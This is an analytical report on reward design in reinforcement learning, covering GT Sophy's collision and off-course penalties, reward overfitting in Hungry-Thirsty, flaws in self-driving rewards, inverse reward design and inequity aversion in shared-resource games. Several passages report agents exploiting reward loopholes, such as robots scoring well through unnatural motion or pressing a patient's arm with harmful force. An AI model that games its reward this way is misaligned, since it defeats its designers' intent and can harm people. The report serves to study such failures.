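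The any-collision penalty did not bring back the excessive caution of the first tests. Sony AI points to the penalty's size and to two changes made in the meantime. GT Sophy had become better at driving around other cars, and it trained against better opponents. Driving skill matters for the same reason that crowding did in the illustration with three policies. An agent that often makes accidental contact earns more reward by hanging back.

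The agent improved partly because the developers changed how it perceived its opponents. At first, they used virtual rays that measured the distance to the nearest car in each direction. The rays could miss a car between them, and the distances did not directly show whether a car was braking. The final version received separate lists of the cars ahead and behind, with details of each car's movement. Sony AI also credits larger neural networks, better learning algorithms and practice in difficult situations. The any-collision penalty therefore failed at first partly because the agent could not yet drive well enough, and a team that judged the penalty by that first test alone might have abandoned it.

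### Why Sarthe needed its own terms

The reward used for Seaside and Maggiore had to be changed for Sarthe, where much faster cars made collisions particularly hard to avoid. When Wurman and colleagues raised the any-collision penalty, the agent became very timid. They added the unsporting-collision penalty to discourage more collisions without raising the penalty for every contact.

Speed also caused a problem with the off-course penalty at Sarthe, where corners were especially easy to cut. On the other tracks, this penalty grew with the square of the speed, so a car that left the road at 300 km/h received four times the penalty of one at 150 km/h. At Sarthe, the squared values became too large, and very large penalties can destabilise training by making the agent's estimates of future reward swing too widely. The developers made the penalty proportional to speed instead. They then doubled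 it in the first and final chicanes, the tight sequences of bends where cutting the corner was most tempting, and switched off the passing bonus there so that an agent could not earn it by taking a shortcut.

Even this did not fix the problems at the start of the race. The cars set off from a standstill and reached the first chicane in a pack. Eight copies of GT Sophy might get through fairly smoothly, but the start was always chaotic when human drivers were among them. The team tried many variations of the reward to find a policy that started acceptably without losing too many places. For the October race, the team used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest.

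### Removing the penalties and changing the opponents

To measure the effect of the collision penalties, Wurman and colleagues trained new agents with some or all of the penalties removed. Teams of four of these agents then raced against four copies of the October version of GT Sophy at Sarthe. The researchers recorded the team score and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough indication of how often a steward might have imposed a penalty.

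The agents became notably more aggressive as the developers removed penalties. One variant dropped only the any-collision penalty and kept the more selective ones, but test drivers and stewards found even these agents much too unsportsmanlike. This fits the explanation that selective penalties leave loopholes, but does not prove it. Removing one of several penalties also reduces the total penalty for contact, which would be expected to produce more contact with or without loopholes. Raising the selective penalties to compensate would have separated the two explanations.

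In another experiment, the developers kept the reward fixed and changed the opponents that GT Sophy met in training. Sony AI trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups:

- Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers earned middling scores and caused many collisions when they met the October version of GT Sophy. The built-in drivers were too uniform to prepare them for anyone else.
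- Agents that trained against opponents prone to causing accidents learned to stay away from other cars, and were not very competitive.
- Agents that trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents did best on both score and conduct.

The same reward therefore produced reckless, timid or fair driving, depending on which opponents the agent trained against. Penalty weights that worked with one set of opponents might not work with another.

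Training GT Sophy only against copies of itself, a common method for games such as Go, did not work well either. A human driver may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that has only raced copies of itself doesn't expect this, so it hits the car in front and receives the penalty, even though the human braked less efficiently. In Go, a player is never penalized for an opponent's weak move.

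These experiments all took place at Sarthe against copies of one agent. They show that the penalties and opponents mattered there, but do not measure how the agents would have treated human drivers.

### The races of July and October 2021

In each event, four GT Sophy cars raced as a team against four of the world's best Gran Turismo players. First place earned 10 points and last place 1, with double points at Sarthe.

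The humans won on 2 July by 86 points to 70. Sony AI reports two collision infractions and one warning for the GT Sophy cars, and one infraction for the humans. About a week earlier, the developers had dealt with agents that shoved opponents off the track. The agents no longer drove in a way that would get them disqualified, but the *Peer Review File* suggests that the correction had gone too far. In their reply to the referees, the developers said that GT Sophy had been timid around other cars in July. At one point at Sarthe, it slowed down and moved over to let a human driver pass.

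In the rematch on 21 October, GT Sophy won by 104 points to 52 and took the first two places in every race. Sarthe had the most incidents. The GT Sophy cars received two penalties there for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The car that started in front collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the road and fell to last place, then recovered to win.

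GT Sophy's higher score in October did not clearly come with cleaner driving. It had two collision infractions in the whole July event and two contact penalties at Sarthe alone in October. With so few races, a difference of one or two penalties is weak evidence that its driving got cleaner or dirtier. The October result is much stronger evidence that GT Sophy had become more competitive than that it had become fairer.

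The reward alone does not explain the win. Between the events, Wurman and colleagues enlarged the neural network, improved the training and the population of opponents, and made small changes to the rewards and to what the agent observed. They also added practice for specific weaknesses, including poor starts and an inability to catch a car 50 to 70 metres ahead. No experiment isolates the effect of the reward changes on the two results.

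People also played a large part in choosing which policies raced. GT Sophy's skills kept fluctuating after its overall performance had stopped improving, so a later policy might be better at slipstreaming but worse in a chicane. The team saved thousands of policies during its experiments, filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off course, and tested the remaining candidates on a series of driving tasks. A committee reviewed the results, along with plots and videos, and picked the few that looked the most competitive and best behaved. After these raced against one another, the committee narrowed the field again, and the finalists raced against Polyphony's test drivers, whose impressions counted in the final decision.

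The reward therefore only had to produce some well-behaved agents, because the committee could discard the others. One of the paper's referees complained that human expertise had gone into almost every stage, from the reward to the choice of policy, and wanted evidence that the approach would work on another task. The developers replied that human judgement was necessary because nobody had defined sportsmanship precisely. When another referee asked whether a policy trained for one track could generalise to a different game, the developers left the question to future work.

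### A reward written by a language model

Designing GT Sophy's reward took years of trial and error. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to replace most of that work with a language model. They gave it a description of the data available from Gran Turismo 7 and a single instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

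In each round, the language model writes ten reward functions, and a filter keeps five. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains one agent on each. A second model, which can also process video, compares the agents in pairs to select the best. One of the researchers watches that agent and describes what is wrong with it, and the language model uses this feedback to write the next ten reward functions. After four rounds, the researchers train a final agent for longer on the best reward.

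The researchers repeated the whole process ten times. They also tested a simpler method in which the language model wrote only one reward per round, and a version in which another model's description replaced the human feedback. Each final agent started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers.

To check conduct, Ma and colleagues measured how long an agent spent touching other cars and how long it spent off course. They trained five GT Sophy agents with Sony's reward and set the limit for each measure at the highest value among the five. They counted any agent that exceeded a limit as finishing last.

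| Version | Met the conduct limits | Finished higher than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human feedback | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, no human feedback | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The best agent from the full system averaged 243 metres behind the leading car, compared with 318 for GT Sophy and 549 for a human expert. But seven of the ten agents did not beat GT Sophy. Human feedback made the largest difference to conduct. Without it, most agents spent too long in contact with other cars or off the track, although the language model had received the same instruction about sportsmanship.

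That instruction is close to a general-purpose objective, since it names no particular event in the game, but the language model wrote specific rewards from it. Ma and colleagues examined 200 of these rewards and found that all had separate terms for collisions, track limits and forward progress, and 59% also rewarded clean overtaking. The model had turned a broad request into much the same kind of tailored penalties that Sony's developers had written by hand, and it also had to choose the weights.

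Those weights were hard to get right. The researchers adjusted the weights of two of the less successful rewards until their scores almost perfectly tracked those of the best reward, then retrained the agents. One retrained agent finished higher than before but had more collisions than expected from the match with the best reward. Two rewards can agree closely on a sample of past driving and still lead to different behaviour, because the agents trained on them reach situations that the sample did not contain.

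The conduct limits are a weaker test than a panel of stewards. Collision time includes contact regardless of who caused it, and it is a poor measure of harm. A tap that spins a rival off the road may last a fraction of a second, much less than harmless contact between two cars leaning on each other along a straight. An aggressive block that forces the other driver to brake adds nothing to the total if the cars never touch. The limits were also fairly lenient, since they came from the worst of five GT Sophy agents on each measure. The races involved one car, one track and the built-in drivers, so they do not show how the agents would behave around people.

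Ma and colleagues also list the terms in the more recent GT Sophy reward that they used for comparison. One is a complicated penalty that applies when the agent is judged to be at fault and is scaled according to the squared difference in velocity. Another is a constant penalty for any collision. Sony had evidently returned to assigning blame, the approach that failed in 2021, but this time it kept a penalty for contact that the blame rule might miss.

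### Other tracks and cars

GT Sophy has since expanded beyond its original three tracks. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes its release to players of Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023, on four circuits. By November of that year it could drive more than 340 cars on nine tracks, and by March 2025 well over 500 cars. A further version followed in December 2025. The developers say they also trained it for better sportsmanship, but the retrospective gives no collision or penalty rates by car or track. Polyphony's decision to make GT Sophy a permanent part of the game suggests that the studio found its conduct acceptable, but doesn't show whether one set of penalties worked everywhere or whether the developers had to retune them, as they had for Sarthe.

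*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) describes a related agent that drives using camera images and motion sensors instead of exact data about other cars. Sony AI says it consistently finished first against 19 opponents on three tracks. It also outperformed the original GT Sophy on the Tokyo track, which the company attributes to its ability to see which way an opponent's car was pointing. GT Sophy had represented each opponent as a single point. Seeing an opponent's direction could help an agent avoid contact as well as overtake, but finishing first does not show that an agent drove fairly.

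Residual-MPPI, a method from a team led by Berkeley researchers, can adjust GT Sophy's behaviour after training. It leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a planning step that modifies its actions, for example to make the car drive more conservatively or stay on course. According to Sony AI, this took as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for the baseline method.

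## How practitioners tune rewards by hand

Sony's developers spent years training GT Sophy, watching it drive and changing its penalties. Most reward designers work in much the same way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two American universities who had each designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen judged rewards by watching the trained agent, and only two by scoring example runs. Seven had caught an agent using a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

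Trial and error can reveal exploits that nobody foresaw. But the designer usually tests one algorithm, with one group of settings, in a few environments, so after enough adjustments the reward may work poorly outside those conditions.

### The Hungry-Thirsty task

Booth and colleagues studied this in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Its task is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. A meal keeps hunger away for only one step, so the agent has to keep eating, which it can do only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step and lasts until the agent drinks at the water.

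A reward of 1 for each step without hunger, and 0 otherwise, matches this task exactly. Designers can also reward progress towards it, such as quenching thirst. Every reward in the study assigns one number to each of four conditions, in the order [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither], so the plain reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Raising the second number encourages the agent to drink, but rewarding the agent for being in a condition is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best.

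### How a reward overfits

In statistics, a model is overfitted when it matches the quirks of its sample so closely that it predicts new data worse than some alternative would. Booth and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards. The candidate rewards correspond to the candidate models, and the conditions of training correspond to the data. They call these conditions a learning context, which consists of an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward r₁ is overfitted to the context D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

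M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

D is a wider range of contexts, and M is the average task score of agents trained with that reward. The task score is always the number of steps without hunger, regardless of which reward the agent was trained with.

To look for overfitting, the researchers tried nine values between −1 and 1 for each of the four conditions. They discarded combinations that clearly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each reward using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values, and then varied the discount factor γ and the learning rate α, which sets how much each new experience changes an estimate. Algorithms that use neural networks were too slow to test on so many rewards, so for those algorithms the researchers compared 107 rewards that people had written by hand.

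The table shows some of the largest reversals. The scores are rounded midpoints of the intervals that Booth and colleagues report after retraining 1,000 times with Q-learning and 30 times with the neural-network algorithms DDQN and A2C.

| Reward | First context | Score | Second context | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | γ = 0.99 | 12,600 | γ = 0.8 | 94,300 |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | γ = 0.99 | 99,100 | γ = 0.5 | 9,900 |
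| [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | α = 0.25 | 27,700 | α = 0.05 | 77,900 |
| [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] | DDQN | 138,900 | A2C | 15,000 |

One possible reason for the first reversal is the size of the values the agent has to learn. An agent that loses 1 on nearly every step has a discounted total near −100 when γ is 0.99, but only near −5 when γ is 0.8. When γ is 0.99, its estimates therefore have to move much further before small differences between actions become visible.

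These are extreme cases, so the researchers also compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For changes in the discount factor or learning rate, τ lay between 0.04 and 0.12. Comparing γ = 0.99 with γ = 0.8 gave a τ of 0.07, which means that the better of two rewards in one setting is also better in the other only about 54 percent of the time. Five of the six pairs of algorithms had a τ between −0.08 and 0.13. The sixth pair, A2C and another neural-network method called PPO, had a τ of 0.25, and the plain reward was the best one for both.

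Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each score in the rankings averages only ten runs. The DDQN reward in the table first scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, and the gap shrank by about half when the researchers repeated the test. The repeats confirm that individual rewards can fail badly in a new context, but they don't show how much of the overall disagreement in the rankings would remain with more runs.

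### Thirty experts and one small grid

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same task. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, to train at least three agents, and to submit the best combination. They received $40, and $10 more if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid.

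The participants' rewards had to work wherever the food and water were. To check this, the researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward and compared how much the agent ate under that policy with how much it ate under the best policy for the plain reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With them in opposite corners, only 14 passed, so 53 percent of these experts had submitted a reward that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least one layout.

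One of the reward functions that failed, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], did not transfer to a grid in which only the distance between food and water had changed. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but rarely thirsty, and earns a little under 0.5 per step. Suppose it goes to eat instead and becomes thirsty after ten steps, the average. In the adjacent layout, the food is three steps away, so the agent earns 1.5 on the way there, 7 while eating and −0.15 on the way back, or about 0.64 per step. In the opposite layout, the food is nine steps away, so the agent earns 4.5 on the way there, 1 for eating once and −0.45 on the way back. That is only about 0.27 per step, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

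The participants' comments suggest why. Twenty-five of them ranked the four conditions from worst to best and assigned numbers in that order. The ranking above is sensible, since being only hungry is better than being hungry and thirsty, but an agent maximises total reward, so it may earn more from a mildly good condition it can hold for 200 steps than from a very good one it has to walk to. Only about 30 percent of participants mentioned anything like this.

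All but one participant added rewards for intermediate progress, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and many kept editing after finding one that described the task correctly. Booth and colleagues classed 15 of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout as having overfitted. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

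The 68 percent figure rests on a looser test than the researchers' formal definition of overfitting. They tested all of each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms instead of the participant's own algorithm and settings. They counted overfitting whenever an earlier reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 with any of the three, even though the submitted reward could still have been better on average. Participants also knew that the $10 bonus depended on the exact combination they submitted, so tailoring the reward to the algorithm was reasonable. The 53 percent is stronger evidence of a mistake, because the assignment called for a reward that worked in every layout.

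Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that is tuned to help a particular algorithm learn. Researchers can then change the second freely and still judge the agent by the first. This doesn't help when nobody can write down the first, which was Sony's difficulty with sportsmanship. The study tested only Hungry-Thirsty, a task with an exact score.

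### The crashes that driving rewards accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for reward faults that a designer can find without relying on any one learning algorithm. They reviewed 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and reconstructed ten of the problem descriptions in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. They proposed eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, and failing any of the others is a warning.

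| Check | Question for the designer | Finding or example in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Clearly so in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How often may the car crash before parking is better? | All 9 accepted far more crashes than human drivers have |
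| Learnable loopholes | Does the reward encourage a bad habit that the agent has learned? | A racing car that always kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | Does it ignore an outcome that matters? | Passenger comfort, for example |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count one outcome twice? | A collision penalty plus repair costs, for example |
| Trial and error | Did the designer tune it to make the agent perform better? | Yes, in all 8 cases where the researchers described their process |
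| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the problem? | 9 of 10 papers |

The first check follows from the principle that a reward should measure results and leave the method to the agent. One paper's reward function penalised lane changes, which are often unnecessary, but the penalty also discourages a car from changing lanes to keep clear of an unpredictable pedestrian.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both totals for nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the crashing car the higher total, presumably because the reward for progress before the crash outweighed the penalty.

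The third check turns this comparison into a measure of risk. Let G be the total reward of a whole trip, and let p be the chance of arriving safely at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose that parking is worth 0, arriving 10 and crashing −90. Driving then has the same expected value as parking when the probability of arriving, p, is 0.9, or one crash for every nine successful trips. If a trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one collision every 95 kilometres. To require 100,000 kilometres between collisions, the designer would have to lower the value of a crash to about −100,000.

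All nine rewards tolerate a crash rate at least 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, since it covers only collisions reported to the police and multiplies the rate for teenagers by 37 to account for alcohol, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error. One of the nine rewards also came from a racing video game, where real-world safety hardly matters. A car trained on one of these rewards might still crash less often than the reward tolerates.

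Lenient penalties have a practical argument in their favor. If the penalty for a crash is 100,000 and the agent can't yet drive, its best policy is not to move, and it may never learn anything else. GT Sophy's early timidity had a similar cause. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or gradually raising the penalty weight to its true value during training, but they did not test either suggestion.

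They also consider where the true value should come from. If every outcome had a price, the designer could add up the prices without inventing weights. Some outcomes already have a price. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million when weighing small changes in the risk of death. Other outcomes are harder to measure. If the reward is proportional to the distance covered, a taxi that drops every passenger halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second taxi.

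The checks take little effort, and a designer could have applied the second one to all nine rewards with pencil and paper. But they find only the faults that somebody thinks to test for. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* extends the comparison of preferences into a numerical score for how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking of possible behaviours. According to the paper's 2025 text, the score can be misleading if the stated preferences don't match what the person really wants.

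### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) accept that designers will make mistakes, so they change how the agent interprets the reward. In their example, Alice, a designer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps of dirt and grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered and her reward doesn't penalise. If the robot takes the reward literally, it drives straight through the lava.

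The proposed robot treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, and only for the kind of map she had in mind when she wrote it. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain on a route. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote and w* the weights she really wants. The robot assumes that she was likely to write w̃ to the extent that it produces behaviour on the training map that is good according to w*:

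P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count when a robot follows w̃ on the training map, and β expresses how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the robot's belief before it sees her reward. Z(w*) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

The training map has no lava, so every route across it has a lava count of zero. The true weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero throughout the formula, so the robot learns nothing about it from Alice's reward and keeps its earlier beliefs about lava. The robot does learn something about grass and dirt, because Alice's weights on them affected the training routes.

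Uncertainty about the reward isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to weights of −10, 0 and +10 for a lava square, and must choose between a direct route across one such square and a detour that reduces its reward by 4. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected reward takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible weights. The direct route then reduces its reward by 10, so it takes the detour.

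They tested this on random maps. The training maps had no lava, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings on every training square but different readings on lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per square. The inferring robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both versions. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted each square into one of the three familiar terrains. The program was fairly likely to label some lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The labels were also not a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements, which made the inferring robot's task harder.

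Z is slow to compute because the robot has to solve a separate planning problem for every reward Alice might have written, to work out how it would have behaved on the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z with a sample of rewards or a simpler formula, but they still describe planning as a bottleneck. Their maps are tiny compared with a racing game in which training one agent takes days.

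The method can also be too cautious. Its worst-case reasoning would make the robot avoid the unfamiliar square even if it held a pot of gold. The researchers expect that robots will have to ask the designer about new things, which brings back some of the human work the method was meant to save. The method assumes that some weighted sum of the available features comes close to the true reward, which might not be the case if the robot saw only the colour of each square.

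Inverse reward design has a further limit with exploitative play, because the robot infers what the designer wants from the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. If ramming already increases the reward on the training track, φ̃ will include many collisions, and the robot will take them as evidence that the designer wants collisions. The method can guard against an exploit that first appears in a new environment, but the designer still has to remove those already present in training.

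The experiment with 30 experts partly supports the central assumption, since 25 of their rewards were right in the easy layout and only 14 in the hard one. It also exposes a weakness in the inference, which treats a designer's errors as random. Most of the experts made the same error, ranking conditions without considering total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had simulated their designer, Alice, and they list systematic human errors as future work.

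Two later methods try to get more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, and the method infers one underlying objective from all of them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments where the current reward might go wrong and shows them to the designer, who can then revise the reward. In simulations, this worked better than choosing environments at random or choosing those that looked hardest. In one useful case, the reward led the self-driving car to crash on an almost empty road with two other vehicles, a failure that a designer who tested only in heavy traffic would have missed.

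### Language models that write rewards for teams

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) use a language model for Overcooked much as Ma and colleagues did for Gran Turismo. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn points only for delivering soup. The language model writes four reward programs, which may reward each cook differently for intermediate steps. The researchers train a new pair of agents with each program, and the model uses the results to write four more. The researchers then select the best program by soup deliveries alone, so a program that teaches the cooks to hoard onions gets no credit for the onion points they collect.

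Scores rose in all four kitchens. In a ring-shaped kitchen where the cooks easily block each other, the average went from 13 with the game's own reward to 153, and in a small shared room it went from 148 to 188. The margins given with these averages describe variation between test episodes, so they don't show how much the results would change if the agents were retrained, though a gain as large as the one in the ring kitchen is unlikely to be luck.

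Urgun and Gungor automated trial and error and used a sensible rule to choose the winning reward. They kept the learning algorithm and its settings fixed, and they report no test of a winning reward in a different kitchen, with unfamiliar partners or under another algorithm. In Hungry-Thirsty, some hand-written rewards stopped working well when the layout or algorithm changed. Choosing the best of eight programs under one set of conditions could overfit in the same way.

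Su, Sun and Yu (2026) go much further in *The End of Reward Engineering*, arguing that an instruction such as "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput" applies equally to 2 robots or 20, in a warehouse or a hospital, while hand-tuned weights do not. They report no experiment of their own to support this, but they propose one that would keep the instruction fixed while changing the number of agents, the obstacles and the goals, and they predict almost no loss of performance. Even if they are right, the language model would write new reward code for each new domain, as it did for Gran Turismo, and that code could be wrong.

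The broadest test so far, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), compares six published methods for automating reward design in robot control and examines 30 of the choices that go into such methods. Only four choices clearly helped across tasks. Later rounds of revision mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms, as human designers tend to do. The researchers also developed a simple recipe on four tasks. It and a variant ranked first and second across all 21 tasks, and kept those places when the tasks used in development were left out. This suggests that the design procedure can transfer to new tasks, though not that any single reward can.

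The same work suggests that choosing rewards by task score may not be a reliable safeguard, because the score itself may be open to exploitation. In simulated walking and crawling, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and judged all nine unnatural. Robots that the researchers had scripted to hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

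## Shared-resource games: penalties for unequal gains

GT Sophy's penalties refer to collisions and track limits, so they apply only to racing games. A designer can instead penalise gaps between agents' rewards. If exploitative play leaves one agent with more reward than the others, this penalty should discourage it, whatever the agents are collecting and however they take it from one another. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in Cleanup and Harvest, two games that researchers now often use to study cooperation between learning agents.

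### Cleaning a river and sparing the last apple

In both games, five agents move around a grid and get 1 point for every apple they collect. Each agent sees only the part of the grid around it.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on water from a distant river. Waste builds up in the river and slows the apples' growth, which stops when waste covers 40 percent of the river. Every episode starts beyond that point, so no agent can eat until at least one cleans the river. Cleaning earns no points, and a cleaner is away from the field while the others eat. Each agent would therefore do better to leave the cleaning to others, but if they all do this, no apples grow and none of them earn points.

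Harvest requires agents to show restraint rather than do work. A missing apple grows back only if other apples are close by. The chance on each step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. The average wait is therefore 20 steps in a dense patch and 200 steps beside a single apple, and a patch that the agents pick bare never recovers. The agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the full point for it, but all the agents lose the apples that could have grown there.

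An agent in either game can also fire a beam that fines another agent 50 points and costs the shooter 1.

Agents are more tempted to over-pick in larger groups. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents in a similar version of Harvest and gradually added more of them. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven soon ate everything. The reward for an apple stayed the same, but each agent in a larger group bore a smaller share of the future loss.

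### The inequity-aversion reward

Hughes and colleagues replaced each agent's reward with

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

rᵢ is what agent i earns from the game on this step, N is the number of agents, and both sums run over all the other agents j. The agent loses α times its average shortfall relative to the others and β times its average lead over them. Hughes and colleagues describe the α and β terms as crude models of envy and guilt, respectively.

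The formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who applied it to games where everyone is paid at once. In Cleanup and Harvest the agents eat at different moments, so on any single step the one that has just eaten would look rich. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which are running totals that fade:

eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

γ is the discount factor, and λ is another number that controls the fading. If γλ is 0.9, an apple counts as 1 on the step when the agent eats it, 0.9 on the next step and about 0.35 ten steps later.

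Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have smoothed rewards of 8, 4 and 2, and A has just eaten an apple. The penalty weights are α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values with which Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results.

| Agent | Smoothed reward | Game reward | Average shortfall | Average lead | Modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.75 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −10.05 |
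| C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −20 |

The guilt penalty here is small on each step, but it applies to A on every step for as long as the gap lasts. With γλ at 0.9, the apple accounts for 1 point of A's lead on the first step, 0.9 on the second, 0.81 on the third and so on, which sums to 10. If A stays ahead, the penalties from the apple will eventually total 0.5, half the reward A received for it.

C can reduce its envy penalty by eating or by making someone else poorer. If it fines A, A's smoothed reward drops to −42 and its own drops to 1. C now trails only B, by 3, so its average shortfall is 1.5. Its modified reward is −1 − 7.5 − 1.1, or about −9.6, instead of −20. The fine destroys 51 points and produces no apples, but it raises C's modified reward by more than 10.

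The formula is a general-purpose objective because it has no terms specific to apples, rivers or fines. But it requires every agent to know what the others have earned, and it uses a higher reward as a sign of bad behaviour.

### Guilt in Cleanup, fines in Harvest

Agents trained only on their own reward did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then tested the guilt and envy terms separately, and each worked well in only one game.

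In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt term, two of them cleaned large amounts of waste throughout and the group collected far more apples. Cleaning is the quickest way for a leading agent to reduce its penalty, because it produces apples for the others to eat. The envy term did not help, because it gives an agent a reason to fine those who are ahead, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

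In Harvest, five agents with the guilt term did only slightly better than selfish ones. The envy term worked much better, and one agent with it was enough to keep the apples growing. That agent fined the others when they over-picked, and they learned to pick less. But the fines wiped out a large part of what the group had earned from its apples.

This difference arises partly because guilt depends on how the rest of the group behaves. Suppose a selfish agent earns 3 over a short period and a cooperative one earns 1. If nine in ten of the other agents cooperate, the selfish agent's average lead is 1.8, but if only one in ten does, its lead is 0.2. Guilt is therefore strong only where cooperation is already common. Hughes and colleagues argue that early training in Cleanup produces several cooperators, so guilt can encourage further cooperation, whereas agents in Harvest start by taking everything.

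It also explains why one agent with the guilt term is not enough. Its selfish partners can benefit from its cleaning without doing any themselves. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that such agents are easy to exploit, which matters most when they play with partners they did not train with.

Timing matters for both terms. An agent that over-picks in Harvest may not suffer for it until hundreds of steps later, and learning algorithms are poor at connecting an action with such a distant result. The inequity penalty arrives immediately, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed it, the benefit disappeared in both games.

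### Agents that are equally greedy

In Harvest, a group can strip the orchard without triggering the inequity penalty if every agent harvests at the same rate, because the penalty applies only when agents' gains differ.

In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in both games and compared inequity aversion with selfish learning, a reward equal to the pair's average, and their own method. In their version of Cleanup, the cleaning beam failed half the time. Equality is 1 when both agents earn the same and 0 when one takes everything.

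| Method | Cleanup, group reward per step | Cleanup, equality | Harvest, group reward per step | Harvest, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

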